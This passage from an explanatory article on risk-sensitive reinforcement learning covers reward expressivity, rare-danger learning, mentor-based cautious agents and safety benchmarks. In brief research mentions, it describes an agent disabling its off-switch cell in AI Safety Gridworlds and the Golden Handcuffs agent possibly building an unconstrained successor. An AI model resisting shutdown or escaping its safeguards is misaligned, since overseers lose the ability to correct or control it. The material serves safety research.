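which is the recursion behind the Bellman equation.

### A choice that depends on past reward

A perfectly ordinary attitude to risk can break the fifth axiom. Suppose that just before the slope, the robot scans a rock, which earns 60 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The owner has no savings and has to cover any overall loss with an expensive loan, so every point below zero counts six times:

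u(G) = G if G is at least 0, and u(G) = 6G if G is negative

| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Scan earned 60 | 0.95 × 150 + 0.05 × 0 = 142.5 | 130 |
| Scan earned nothing | 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × (−360) = 67.5 | 70 |

A robot that has earned 60 points should take the shortcut, because it can crash without leaving the owner in debt. If the robot has earned nothing, it should take the detour. This policy has an average utility of 106.25, compared with 105 for always taking the shortcut and 100 for always taking the detour.

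Suppose the robot's state records only its position. Under a Markov reward, each route's expected future return then doesn't depend on what the scan earned. The reward can make the two routes tie, so that every policy is optimal, including the right one, but it can't make the right policy the only optimal one. Godbout and Durand note that there is always a policy that depends only on the current state and maximises expected return.

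### Why a second reward cannot copy the utility

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general result about whether one reward function can produce a return that is a curved function of another's return. Economists usually model risk aversion with a curve on which each extra point is worth less than the last.

Suppose both rewards use the same discount factor, at least 0.5 and below 1, and rank all infinite sequences of transitions in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that the second return must then equal the first multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This changes the units but leaves the attitude to risk as it was. The result rules out the standard risk-averse utilities:

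- exponential utility;
- isoelastic utility, which is a power of the return or its logarithm;
- quadratic utility, G − αG², over the range where it increases.

Their proof is geometric, but a small example illustrates the idea. Suppose three transitions have rewards 0, 1 and 0.3, and γ = 0.5. Repeating the third transition forever gives a return of 0.6. Some sequence of the other two also gives exactly 0.6, because successive rewards are weighted by 1, ½, ¼ and so on, like the digits of a binary number.

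The second reward function must rank these two sequences equally. If it gives the first two transitions rewards of a and b, the mixed sequence returns 2a + 0.6(b − a). Repeating the third transition must return the same, so its reward must be a + 0.3(b − a), again 30% of the way from the first reward to the second. The same argument fixes the reward of any other transition, so the second reward function can only shift and rescale the first. With γ below 0.5, such sequences can't produce every value in between, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether the result still holds.

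The theorem covers all sequences, including any that the environment makes impossible. In an environment shaped like a tree, where the robot can reach each end point in only one way, the designer can attach any utility to the end points. The original slope has this shape, which is why a crash penalty above 300 was enough to make the robot take the detour. Skalse and Abate object that designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

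They also require a reward to rank all policies correctly, which is a strict requirement. Making one chosen policy optimal is much easier if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the state, because the designer can give 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. But the designer must already know the right policy. A correct ranking matters in practice because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task.

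Whether a reward function can express exponential utility depends on which discount factors are allowed. Without discounting, past rewards rescale later preferences but never reverse them. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with this property have a Markov reward if the discount factor may vary between transitions and exceed 1. With β = 0.02, each step that loses a point would have a factor of about 1.02. Skalse and Abate use one fixed discount factor, which rules this out.

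Ordinary discounting makes exponential utility harder to handle because the stakes shrink over time. If β = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, the robot takes the detour when it starts at the slope but the shortcut when it arrives there after 100 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) presents algorithms for the discounted case and reports finding no earlier table-based method for learning the best policy that depends only on the state.

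### Adding past reward to the state

The usual reply is to let the robot keep a record of what it has earned. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this record the *stock*. Without discounting, the new reward for a step is

u(stock after the step) − u(stock before the step)

These differences add up to the utility of the final total, minus a constant. A risk-neutral agent that maximises their expected sum therefore maximises expected utility. The new rewards for the shortcut are as follows.

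| | Scan earned 60 | Scan earned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine steps | −1 | −6 |
| Arriving on the tenth step | +99 | +144 |
| Crashing on the tenth step | −51 | −306 |
| Expected total, shortcut | 82.5 | 67.5 |
| Expected total, detour | 70 | 70 |

The robot now takes the shortcut after a successful scan and the detour otherwise. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because the new reward depends on the stock as well as on the original state and action.

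With discounting, Ávila Pires and colleagues have to rescale the stock at each step. The conversion then works only for utilities whose shape stays the same when every return shrinks by the factor γ. The loan utility satisfies this condition because it consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, but exponential utility does not. In tasks without a fixed end, their result also requires that a small change in return never causes a jump in utility.

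*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that, in undiscounted problems, step-by-step planning that keeps no record of past reward can exactly maximise only linear and exponential utilities. This holds even if the agent tracks the whole distribution of future returns. GUBS, which adds a bonus for reaching the goal to the utility of cost, needs a step count for the same reason.

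This requires a larger state. Suppose the loan utility applies to the total over eight missions. On each of the first seven, the robot takes one of two routes and gets one of two scan results, so a robot that survives them all has one of 4⁷ = 16,384 possible records. These records give only 29 different totals. If the rewards varied from mission to mission, there could be as many totals as records. Marthe and colleagues note that the number of possible returns may grow exponentially with the number of steps, but grows only linearly for some simple rewards.

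The robot also learns more slowly if it treats each total separately, because crashing when it has 60 points tells it nothing about crashing when it has none. It can avoid some of this slowdown by updating its estimates for every total after each move, as the Q-learning versions of GUBS do.

Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a neural network that takes the stock as an extra input. By changing the starting stock, they could get a single trained agent to reach different final scores in the video game Pong. Similarly, one trained robot on the slope could serve owners with different savings.

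### Criteria that still resist

CVaR isn't an expected utility. The conversion applies only to the average shortfall below a fixed threshold z, so the designer still has to find the right threshold. At α = 0.2, the two routes compare as follows.

| Threshold z | Shortfall, shortcut | Shortfall, detour | Route with less shortfall | z − shortfall/α for that route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7.5 | 20 | Shortcut | 52.5 |
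| 70 | 6.5 | 0 | Detour | 70 |

A robot that starts with a threshold of 90 takes the wrong route even though it maximises its reward. Finding the right threshold, 70, requires comparing different thresholds. Ávila Pires and colleagues do this with a grid search over the starting stock, and the designer has to choose the search range for each case.

A reward function cannot fully express a variance penalty either. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. With a large enough variance penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty of expressing this preference as a reward to the fifth axiom, and propose adding the first reward to the state. With that change, a reward function can produce the right policy. But a variance penalty also violates independence,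 so no reward function can reproduce its ranking of all gambles.

A limit on expected cost fails for a similar reason. If the crash limit is 1%, the detour ranks above the shortcut, which breaks the limit. Suppose each route is then taken with only 20% probability, and the detour is taken the other 80% of the time. For the shortcut, this mixture has a crash probability of exactly 1%, which meets the limit, and an expected return of 72.5. For the detour, the mixture is still the detour, with an expected return of 70. The mixture with the shortcut now ranks higher, and this reversal violates independence.

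The best policy here is random, but Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. If a policy that mixes two actions is optimal, each action must also be optimal alone, like the two routes when they tie at a penalty of 300. More generally, they prove that a single reward can reproduce a combination of several objectives only if the combination is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of them.

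"Never risk an overall loss" is another goal that no reward function can express, even with the stock in the state. Under this goal, a policy scores 1 if it cannot produce a negative return and 0 otherwise. A safe policy therefore ranks above an unsafe one. But a gamble between either policy and a certain loss scores 0, so the preference disappears, which violates independence. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that an agent can still plan for this goal in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps if it uses whole distributions of returns instead of averages.

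Some safety rules concern what the robot could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, the designer can write a reward for this rule by listing the states from which the robot can't return. That list differs between environments, so no single reward works in all of them.

### Three claims about the limits of reward

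People who say that rewards cannot make an agent safe may mean that a particular reward is badly chosen. Knox and colleagues support this claim for self-driving cars with an audit of published reward functions. The audit shows that designers choose poor numbers, but not that better numbers are impossible. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite it in arguing that designers should sometimes choose a utility first and then use the formula to derive the reward. This would remove one source of error, though a designer can also choose the wrong utility.

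Skalse and Abate defend a stronger claim, that no simple reward expresses the aim. The evidence is mathematical, so the claim depends only on which rewards count as simple. A reward can express the loan utility if it depends on both position and stock, but not if it depends on position alone. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. They find that some can express everything the others can, but suspect that none of these most expressive ones is practical to optimise in general.

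Recent work often looks beyond the standard sum of rewards. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) changes how the agent combines rewards over time, without taking a position on the reward hypothesis. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the hypothesis a barrier to progress on long tasks such as the video game Zelda, because nobody knows how to break their values into a workable hierarchy. This objection is about computation, since a reward could express a goal correctly and still be of little use for planning.

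The most radical claim is that expected utility is the wrong standard. Risk aversion alone doesn't support this claim, because the owner with the expensive loan is risk-averse and still maximises expected utility. Accepting the claim requires rejecting one of the first four axioms, and no theorem or robot experiment can settle whether a designer should. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is a separate matter from which goals they can rationally hold.

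They also discuss a condition that static CVaR fails: the best action after some history should not depend on what could have happened earlier but didn't. The robot that changes its route because of an easy job it didn't get violates this condition. Dynamic risk measures, which Majumdar and Pavone recommend for robots, avoid this problem because the robot sticks to its plan, but they still violate independence when all the randomness occurs in a single step.

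The case for abandoning independence is stronger when the limit is imposed from outside. If a licence permits crashes on at most 1% of trips, the owner has a good reason to treat 1% and 1.1% very differently, whatever the axioms require. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that constrained problems don't always fit their definition of a goal. David Abel, one of those colleagues, later co-wrote *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), which describes the assumptions that link rewards to preferences as one choice among many and calls for a full study of the alternatives.

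## Learning about a danger that is rarely observed

A designer can choose a suitable reward and attitude to risk and still end up with a reckless robot. Every criterion applied to the slope so far assumes that the crash probability is known to be 5%. A robot that has to estimate this probability from experience may see dozens of safe crossings before it sees a crash.

### How long a danger can stay hidden

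If each crossing ends in a crash with probability p, the first crash comes on crossing number 1/p on average. The probability of no crash in n crossings is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Crash probability | Average number of crossings up to the first crash | Chance of no crash in 20 crossings | Crossings needed for a 95% chance of at least one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 82% | 299 |
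| 0.1% | 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |

A record with no crashes still provides evidence about the risk. After n crossings without a crash, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below about 3/n. After 20 such crossings, this limit is about 15%, which is above the 13.3% at which the risk-neutral robot switches routes, so the robot still can't be confident that the shortcut is worth taking. Showing with the same confidence that a route's crash probability is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 crossings without a crash.

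A robot that nobody can repair stops choosing routes once it crashes. While it is still choosing, its own records therefore contain no crashes, however dangerous the slope is. Its information about crashes has to come from another source, such as other robots, a simulator or a person.

### Why no objective helps when the estimate is zero

In the small driving task of Löhr and colleagues, extra weight on bad outcomes had no effect while the records contained no crashes. The other objectives fail in the same way on the slope. If the robot's estimate is simply the share of recorded crossings that ended in a crash, a clean record makes the shortcut appear to return 90 every time:

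- A larger failure penalty changes nothing, because the robot multiplies it by zero.
- The shortcut's variance is zero, and every risk measure scores it at 90, including the worst case.
- The shortcut meets any limit on the crash probability, even a limit of zero.

One remedy, dating back to Laplace in the 18th century, is to add one imaginary crash and one imaginary safe crossing to the records. After five safe crossings, the estimated crash probability is 1/7, or 14.3%, and a risk-neutral robot takes the detour. After six, it is 12.5%, and the robot takes the shortcut. A robot that judges routes by the worst 5% of trips takes the detour until the records show 149 safe crossings. The imaginary crash lets the risk objectives affect the choice of route again, but how long the robot stays cautious now depends on data that the designer made up.

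### Counting the agent's own slips

Two standard learning methods can learn to handle the same danger differently, even after both have encountered it many times. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a cliff walk on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, with a cliff filling the bottom row between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. Every move works as intended, so the only danger comes from exploration, in which the agent picks a random action on 10% of moves.

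The shortest path runs along the edge, where ten cells border the cliff. The agent acts randomly 10% of the time, and a quarter of its random actions point down, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of these cells and about a 22% chance over the whole walk.

Q-learning learns the path along the edge. Its update uses the value of the *best* next action, so it values each cell as if the agent were about to stop exploring. The agent does not stop, so it keeps falling off during training. The other method, *SARSA*, uses the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, even if it is a random one:

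Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. It gives a low value to cells on the cliff edge because some of the agent's later moves end in a fall. The agent therefore learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, and it collects more reward per episode during training than the Q-learning agent. The same contrast appears in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), in simulations where the agents explore on 30% of moves.

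Suppose that the 5% crash probability on the slope came entirely from the robot's own random moves. Q-learning would value the shortcut at 90 and SARSA at 82.5, so the robot would take it under either method. With a failure penalty of 400, SARSA's value would fall to 65 and a robot trained with it would take the detour, while Q-learning's value would stay at 90. Q-learning's value is correct if the designer switches off the random moves after training, but SARSA's is correct while they continue.

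The difference fades if the agent gradually explores less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that SARSA also learns the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state while the share of random actions shrinks to zero.

Both methods count falls caused by the environment. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Policy Convergence in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2026) simulates a cliff walk in which wind sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and falling loses 100. In this task, heavier discounting makes the best path longer and safer, whereas on the slope it made the robot accept more risk. Discounting shrinks the distant goal reward but hardly reduces the penalty for a fall that could happen within a few steps, so the agent has less reason to take the shorter path along the edge.

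SARSA's caution does not help with a danger that occurs once in a thousand crossings, because the agent has to fall repeatedly before it learns to keep away.

### Forgetting a danger after learning to avoid it

Even an agent that has crashed often enough to learn about a danger may later forget it. A table of Q-values keeps the low value of a dangerous state until the agent visits that state again, but in a neural network, training on other states can change that value.

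A deep Q-learning agent usually trains on random samples from a store of recent experience, called a replay buffer. Once the agent has learned to avoid a danger, experience without crashes gradually replaces the old crashes in the buffer. The agent then has no examples to keep its value estimates for the dangerous states low, and it may drift back towards them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) points out that a large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the crash. Keeping all past experience doesn't solve the problem either, since crashes become an ever smaller share of it.

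They demonstrated the effect with a simple game. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right. The player earns more reward higher up, but falls off if it goes too far. The best policy is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. A deep Q-learning agent soon learned to avoid falling, but with further training it switched to always moving right and fell again.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network F that learns to recognise states shortly before a catastrophe. Whenever the agent crashes, the algorithm stores the last few states in a danger buffer, which it never empties. It stores other states in a safe buffer. F trains on equal numbers from both, and the agent's learning target becomes

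target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. Because half of F's training examples always come from the danger buffer, one old crash continues to count however much safe experience follows. This also means that F generally overstates how likely a crash is.

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying old catastrophes more often didn't improve on ordinary deep Q-learning. How well intrinsic fear worked depended on how many steps before a crash counted as dangerous. In pole balancing, a warning five steps ahead sometimes came too late for the agent to recover, so Lipton and colleagues extended the warning to 20 steps.

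Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three Atari video games tested, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points.

They also prove that the fear penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most λε if an optimal policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε. This bound doesn't help on the slope, where the optimal risk-neutral policy enters the danger zone on every trip. This early method, from 2016, needs crashes to learn from.

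### A driving test with too few crashes

Löhr and colleagues tested agents that had some records of a hazard, but often too few to show how dangerous it was. They used the small driving task described earlier and a larger map of 100 × 120 cells. On the larger map, a belt of 329 hazard cells lies across a pass between two obstacles, and the car can either cross the belt or drive around it. Each hazard cell has a 1.2% chance of causing a crash. The car loses 1 point per step and 40 for a crash, and gains 300 for reaching the goal.

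| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 91 | 136 |
| Hazard cells crossed | 12 | 0 |
| Crash probability | 13.5% | 0% |
| Expected return | 169.4 | 164 |

The crash probability on the shortcut is 1 − 0.988¹² = 13.5%, so each extra point of crash penalty lowers the shortcut's expected return by 0.135. Another 40 points would erase its 5.4-point lead, so raising the penalty from 40 to just over 80 would make the detour the better route on average.

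The agents could not explore. They planned from fixed records that contained 10,000 crash-free visits to every safe cell and between 1 and 400 visits to every hazard cell. For each number of visits, Löhr and colleagues generated 30 sets of records and drove each planned route 1,000 times. They compared three agents:

- **The average-case agent** estimated each cell's crash probability from its records and maximised expected return. It took the shortcut however many visits it had, and crashed on about 13% of drives.
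- **The agent with CVaR** used the same estimates but judged routes by the worst tenth of drives. It behaved like the average-case agent up to 67 visits per hazard cell. With 90 visits, it still crossed the belt in 73% of cases. It was safe only from 167 visits.
- **The agent with CVaR and ranges** replaced each estimate with a set of plausible probabilities. It took the detour even with a single visit per hazard cell and never crashed.

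At 167 visits per hazard cell, the records contain about 55,000 visits to the belt and roughly 660 crashes. The second agent probably needed this many visits because its planner could choose cells with no recorded crashes, which have an estimated risk of zero. After 67 visits, a hazard cell has a 45% chance of having no recorded crashes, and the planner can find a path through such cells. After 167 visits, the chance falls to 13%, which makes such paths much harder to find.

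The comparison is somewhat unfair to this second agent, because it treats every hazard cell as a separate unknown. If it were designed to treat all 329 cells as equally dangerous, it could pool their records. Visiting each cell once would produce at least one crash about 98% of the time, and with pooled records, one crash would be enough to make the agent take the detour. However, a designer doesn't always know which places are equally dangerous, and the agent with ranges doesn't need this information.

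### How the agent builds its ranges

The ranges come from asking how well each possible crash probability explains the records. If a cell has k visits and c crashes, the likelihood of a crash probability p is

pᶜ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᶜ

The likelihood is largest when p equals the ordinary estimate, c/k. The agent keeps every p whose likelihood is at least 15% of that maximum. If there are no crashes, the maximum is 1 and the agent keeps every p from zero to 1 − 0.15^(1/k).

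| Records for a cell | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 visit, no crash | 0% | 0% to 85% |
| 8 visits, no crash | 0% | 0% to 21% |
| 20 visits, no crash | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 20 visits, 1 crash | 5% | 0.3% to 20% |

Researchers call such a set of probabilities a *credal set*. For each cell, the agent plans with whichever end of the range gives the worse result. This is usually the upper end, but not always, because a car that crashes early loses fewer points for steps than one that crashes late. The agent then chooses the route with the best CVaR under these pessimistic assumptions. As with other sound methods for CVaR, it has to track the steps taken so far.

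On the slope, a robot that judges routes by the worst tenth of trips (CVaR) accepts the shortcut only if the crash probability is below 1.33%. With ranges built this way from records of whole crossings, it takes the detour until it has records of 142 crossings without a crash. If the true crash probability is 5%, the chance of that happening is less than one in a thousand. A risk-neutral robot with the same ranges needs only 14 crossings without a crash, which happens 49% of the time at the same crash probability. CVaR makes the robot reject risks it knows about, and the ranges also keep it from trusting a short record without crashes.

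Löhr and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated hospital, where the program had to decide whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Some patients had sepsis with unusual symptoms, but the training data included very few of them. A risk-averse training method avoided disastrous decisions once it had seen some of these patients, but failed when the data contained none. The method with credal sets performed almost equally well in all cases, though its advantage shrank as the data improved.

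Credal sets make an agent wary of unfamiliar places, which are not necessarily dangerous. In the driving test, the agent preferred the detour partly because every cell on it had 10,000 visits without a crash. Even so, the ranges for those cells allowed a crash probability of up to 2.5% over the whole detour. If every cell on the map had the same small number of visits, all without a crash, the agent would take the shortcut, because the shortcut has fewer cells and so a lower maximum crash probability.

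The cautious robot can make the opposite mistake. If the slope were harmless, the robot would still take the detour and lose 20 points on every trip. It would never learn that the slope was harmless, because it would never make the 142 crossings itself.

A simulator can supply some of the missing crashes. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, train an agent in many simulated versions of a task, where catastrophes do no harm. In pole balancing, for example, the length of the pole varies. The agent trains several neural networks to predict what will happen, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain the predictions are. In the new environment, the agent judges each plan by the worst half of the predicted outcomes, or subtracts a penalty from the plan's score for the predicted chance of a catastrophe. It updates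 its predictions as it acts.

On four simulated tasks, this method earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes than the methods it was compared with. It relies on the practice environments having dangers similar to those in the new environment.

### An agent that has to try everything

Without a simulator or outside records, an agent can learn whether an unfamiliar action is safe only by trying it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every world will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

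"Every world" here means every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The environment need not be Markov, and it never resets. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in all these environments, its expected future reward converges to the best available from its current position. This is a modest standard, because an agent at the bottom of a shaft meets it by doing as well as possible there.

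The theorem assumes that, with rewards between 0 and 1, no course of action in the true world leads to rewards that stay close to 1 forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Under it, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can't destroy itself as incapacitated, because an agent with any real power to act in the world normally has some way to do so.

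The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it eventually stops jumping off a cliff that it keeps passing. There could be a second world that has matched the true one so far, but in which one more jump would bring maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it doesn't jump in the second one either, and it always falls short of the best possible reward there. That violates the guarantee, which covers both worlds, so the agent can't stop jumping.

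If each exploratory attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, continued exploration will eventually destroy it. The agent could survive by exploring rarely enough to keep the total risk finite, but it would then lose the guarantee that its shortfall eventually vanishes. A similar result holds for a weaker guarantee, which only requires the average shortfall over time to vanish.

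The theorem concerns the infinite long run, so destruction might come only after a very long time. It also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance. If a designer can reliably tell the robot that nothing good lies beyond the cliff, this removes the reason to jump.

An agent can also give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe one that gets a reward of 0.5 per step from a familiar action. A second action might give a reward of 1 from some unknown time onwards, but has a 50% chance of never giving any. With a discount factor of 0.9, one immediate try raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a reward, but that seems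 acceptable when exploring could be fatal.

Their own proposal, like Plaut and colleagues', relies on a mentor. The agent hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) develop this idea in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, which describes an agent that becomes cautious whenever something new happens. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers worlds with a reward of −L, where L is a large number. It gives some probability to every computable world, and more to those that a short program can describe. Some of these worlds behave as usual until a new event occurs, after which the reward is −L forever. Past experience can't rule these worlds out, because the event hasn't happened yet.

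This avoids the problem of the zero estimate, since the agent never gives disaster a probability of exactly zero. If q is the probability of permanent disaster from now on, the agent's expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1) · q

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, this happens at the latest when q reaches 0.2%. While things go well, the agent already expects rewards close to the maximum, so it could gain little and lose a lot by trying something new. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from what the mentors do.

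Ebtekar and Cohen prove two guarantees, one of which concerns performance. Over the first T steps, the expected number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any small ε above zero. These steps make up a shrinking share of T, so the agent eventually matches or beats every mentor almost all the time. The proof assumes that real rewards are never negative.

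The other guarantee concerns safety. For any event that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history, let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own reward-maximising policy will never trigger the event unless a mentor has already done so. So if no mentor would ever take a certain catastrophic action, and a short enough program can recognise it, the agent won't take it either.

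The performance guarantee weakens as the events to be avoided become harder to describe. Each extra bit of description doubles the required L, and the bound on lost performance contains terms that grow with the square of L or faster. Learning from the mentors also takes a long time. Under the schedule in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.99, random handovers alone leave a mentor in control on about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth.

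The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the mentors on the slope always take the detour, then with a large enough L the robot never enters the shortcut, even if it is safe, because "the robot enters the shortcut" is easy to describe. If a mentor takes the shortcut, the guarantee no longer rules it out for the robot, which may then run the same 5% risk. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more adventurous mentors could help, provided someone can establish that those mentors are safe.

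No computer can run the agent exactly as they define it, because the agent has to consider every computable world. They have not tested an approximation, and they note that experiments will have to show whether one can be both safe and useful on real tasks. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be powerless to stop.

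## What simulated robot benchmarks measure and show

Researchers have tested many methods simpler than Golden Handcuffs on simulated robots. Most of these tests use shared sets of tasks, called benchmarks, so that different methods face the same dangers.

### A robot among hazards

A typical example is the Goal task in Safety Gymnasium, in which a small robot drives around an arena scattered with hazards. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes the standard set-up. The robot detects the goal and the hazards with simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances. It gains reward as it approaches the goal and loses reward as it moves away. Entering a hazard adds to its cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit on expected cost is 25 per episode.

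CRAX, the benchmark from Tomilin and colleagues, has a harder version of this task. Whenever the robot reaches a goal, another appears, so the reward depends mainly on how many goals it reaches in the time available. The quickest route to the next goal often runs through a hazard. In a sample episode, an agent trained on reward alone drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while one trained with a cost limit drove round most of the hazards and reached 31.

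These tasks grew out of much simpler ones. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of safety problems on grids of at most 10 × 10 cells. The agent typically loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Each grid also has a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures how well it does what the designers want. In one grid, the shortcut crosses a cell with a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, while a safe detour passes a button that disables the cell. The designers want the agent to take the risky shortcut, because the cell represents people switching the agent off, which it should not try to prevent. In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, which has simulated physics and an explicit cost signal. Safety Gymnasium followed in 2023.

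### Cost without destruction

Entering a hazard in these tasks usually counts as a violation only while the robot is inside it, and the robot can still use its remaining steps to collect reward. The scores therefore measure how much time a policy spends in violation, and only indirectly how much risk of destruction it would accept.

Suppose each unit of cost carried a 1% chance of wrecking the robot. An episode at the cost limit of 25 would have a 22% chance of wrecking it, and one with a cost of 100 would have a 63% chance. On the slope, where a crash has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 would let the robot crash on every trip.

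A policy can meet the cost limit and still collide often. Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, tested a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier on Safety Gymnasium. Its average cost was 23.1, within the customary limit, but it collided in 52% of 60 test episodes. A policy trained with CPO averaged a cost of 15.2 and collided in 43%.

### Eight learning methods compared

CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Besides the Goal task, they include pushing a block among hazards, running under a speed limit and walking with certain feet off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies with seven safe learning methods and with PPO, a standard policy gradient method that ignores cost. They ran each method with ten random seeds, for 500 million steps per run. They called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. The safe method with the highest reward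 won the task.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe tasks out of 8, at levels 1 / 2 / 3 | Wins at levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 7 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 7 / 8 / 8 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| PPOPID | Lagrange multiplier with a more responsive controller | 8 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| PPOSauté | Remaining budget added to the state | 3 / 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
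| P3O | Penalty that grows while the policy breaks the limit | 5 / 6 / 6 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| FOCOPS | Limits how far each update can change the policy | 6 / 7 / 7 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| CRPO | Improves reward when within the limit, reduces cost otherwise | 6 / 5 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 0 |

No method dominated. PPOLag met the limit in 23 of the 24 cases but won only two, both at the easiest level. P3O won eight and FOCOPS six, but P3O broke the limit in seven cases and FOCOPS in four.

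A method can win even when the robot fails to do the job. In the hardest version of the foot-lifting task, P3O won with a reward of 0.1. All five methods that met the cost limit earned almost nothing, while PPO earned 15.6 at a cost of 136.

Some failures were also very narrow. In the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS earned 37.2 points, more than any other method, but counted as unsafe because its average cost was 25.1. PPOLag ranked first among the safe methods, with 34.3 points and a cost of 24.9. The 0.2 difference in cost is well within the margin of error for scores on this task, which is roughly 5%.

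PPOCost uses the same fixed penalty in every task, one point per unit of cost. It was safe on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level but only two at the hardest. In the block-pushing task, its cost was 151 at the easiest level and 418 at the hardest, so the penalty was far too small. In the speed-limit task, the same penalty brought the cost down to 1.0, well below the cost limit, and the agent earned about 9% less than PPOLag.

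### What safety costs in reward

The reward lost by obeying the limit varies greatly between tasks. The table compares PPO with the best safe method at the easiest level.

| Task | PPO: reward | PPO: cost | Best safe method: reward | Best safe method: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 64.5 | 228 | 64.3 | 24.4 |
| Goal | 36.6 | 100 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 127.0 | 45 | 114.5 | 24.7 |
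| Running under a speed limit | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12.0 |

Pushing the block safely lowers the reward by less than 1%. In the speed-limit task, the reward drops by more than half because running fast earns the reward.

But these differences also depend on how well each method learned. In the middle version of the Goal task, FOCOPS scored 73.3 points with a cost of 24.6, while PPO, which has no cost limit, scored 30.0 with a cost of 97. The best policy without a cost limit can't score lower than the best policy with one, so PPO must have scored far below what was possible.

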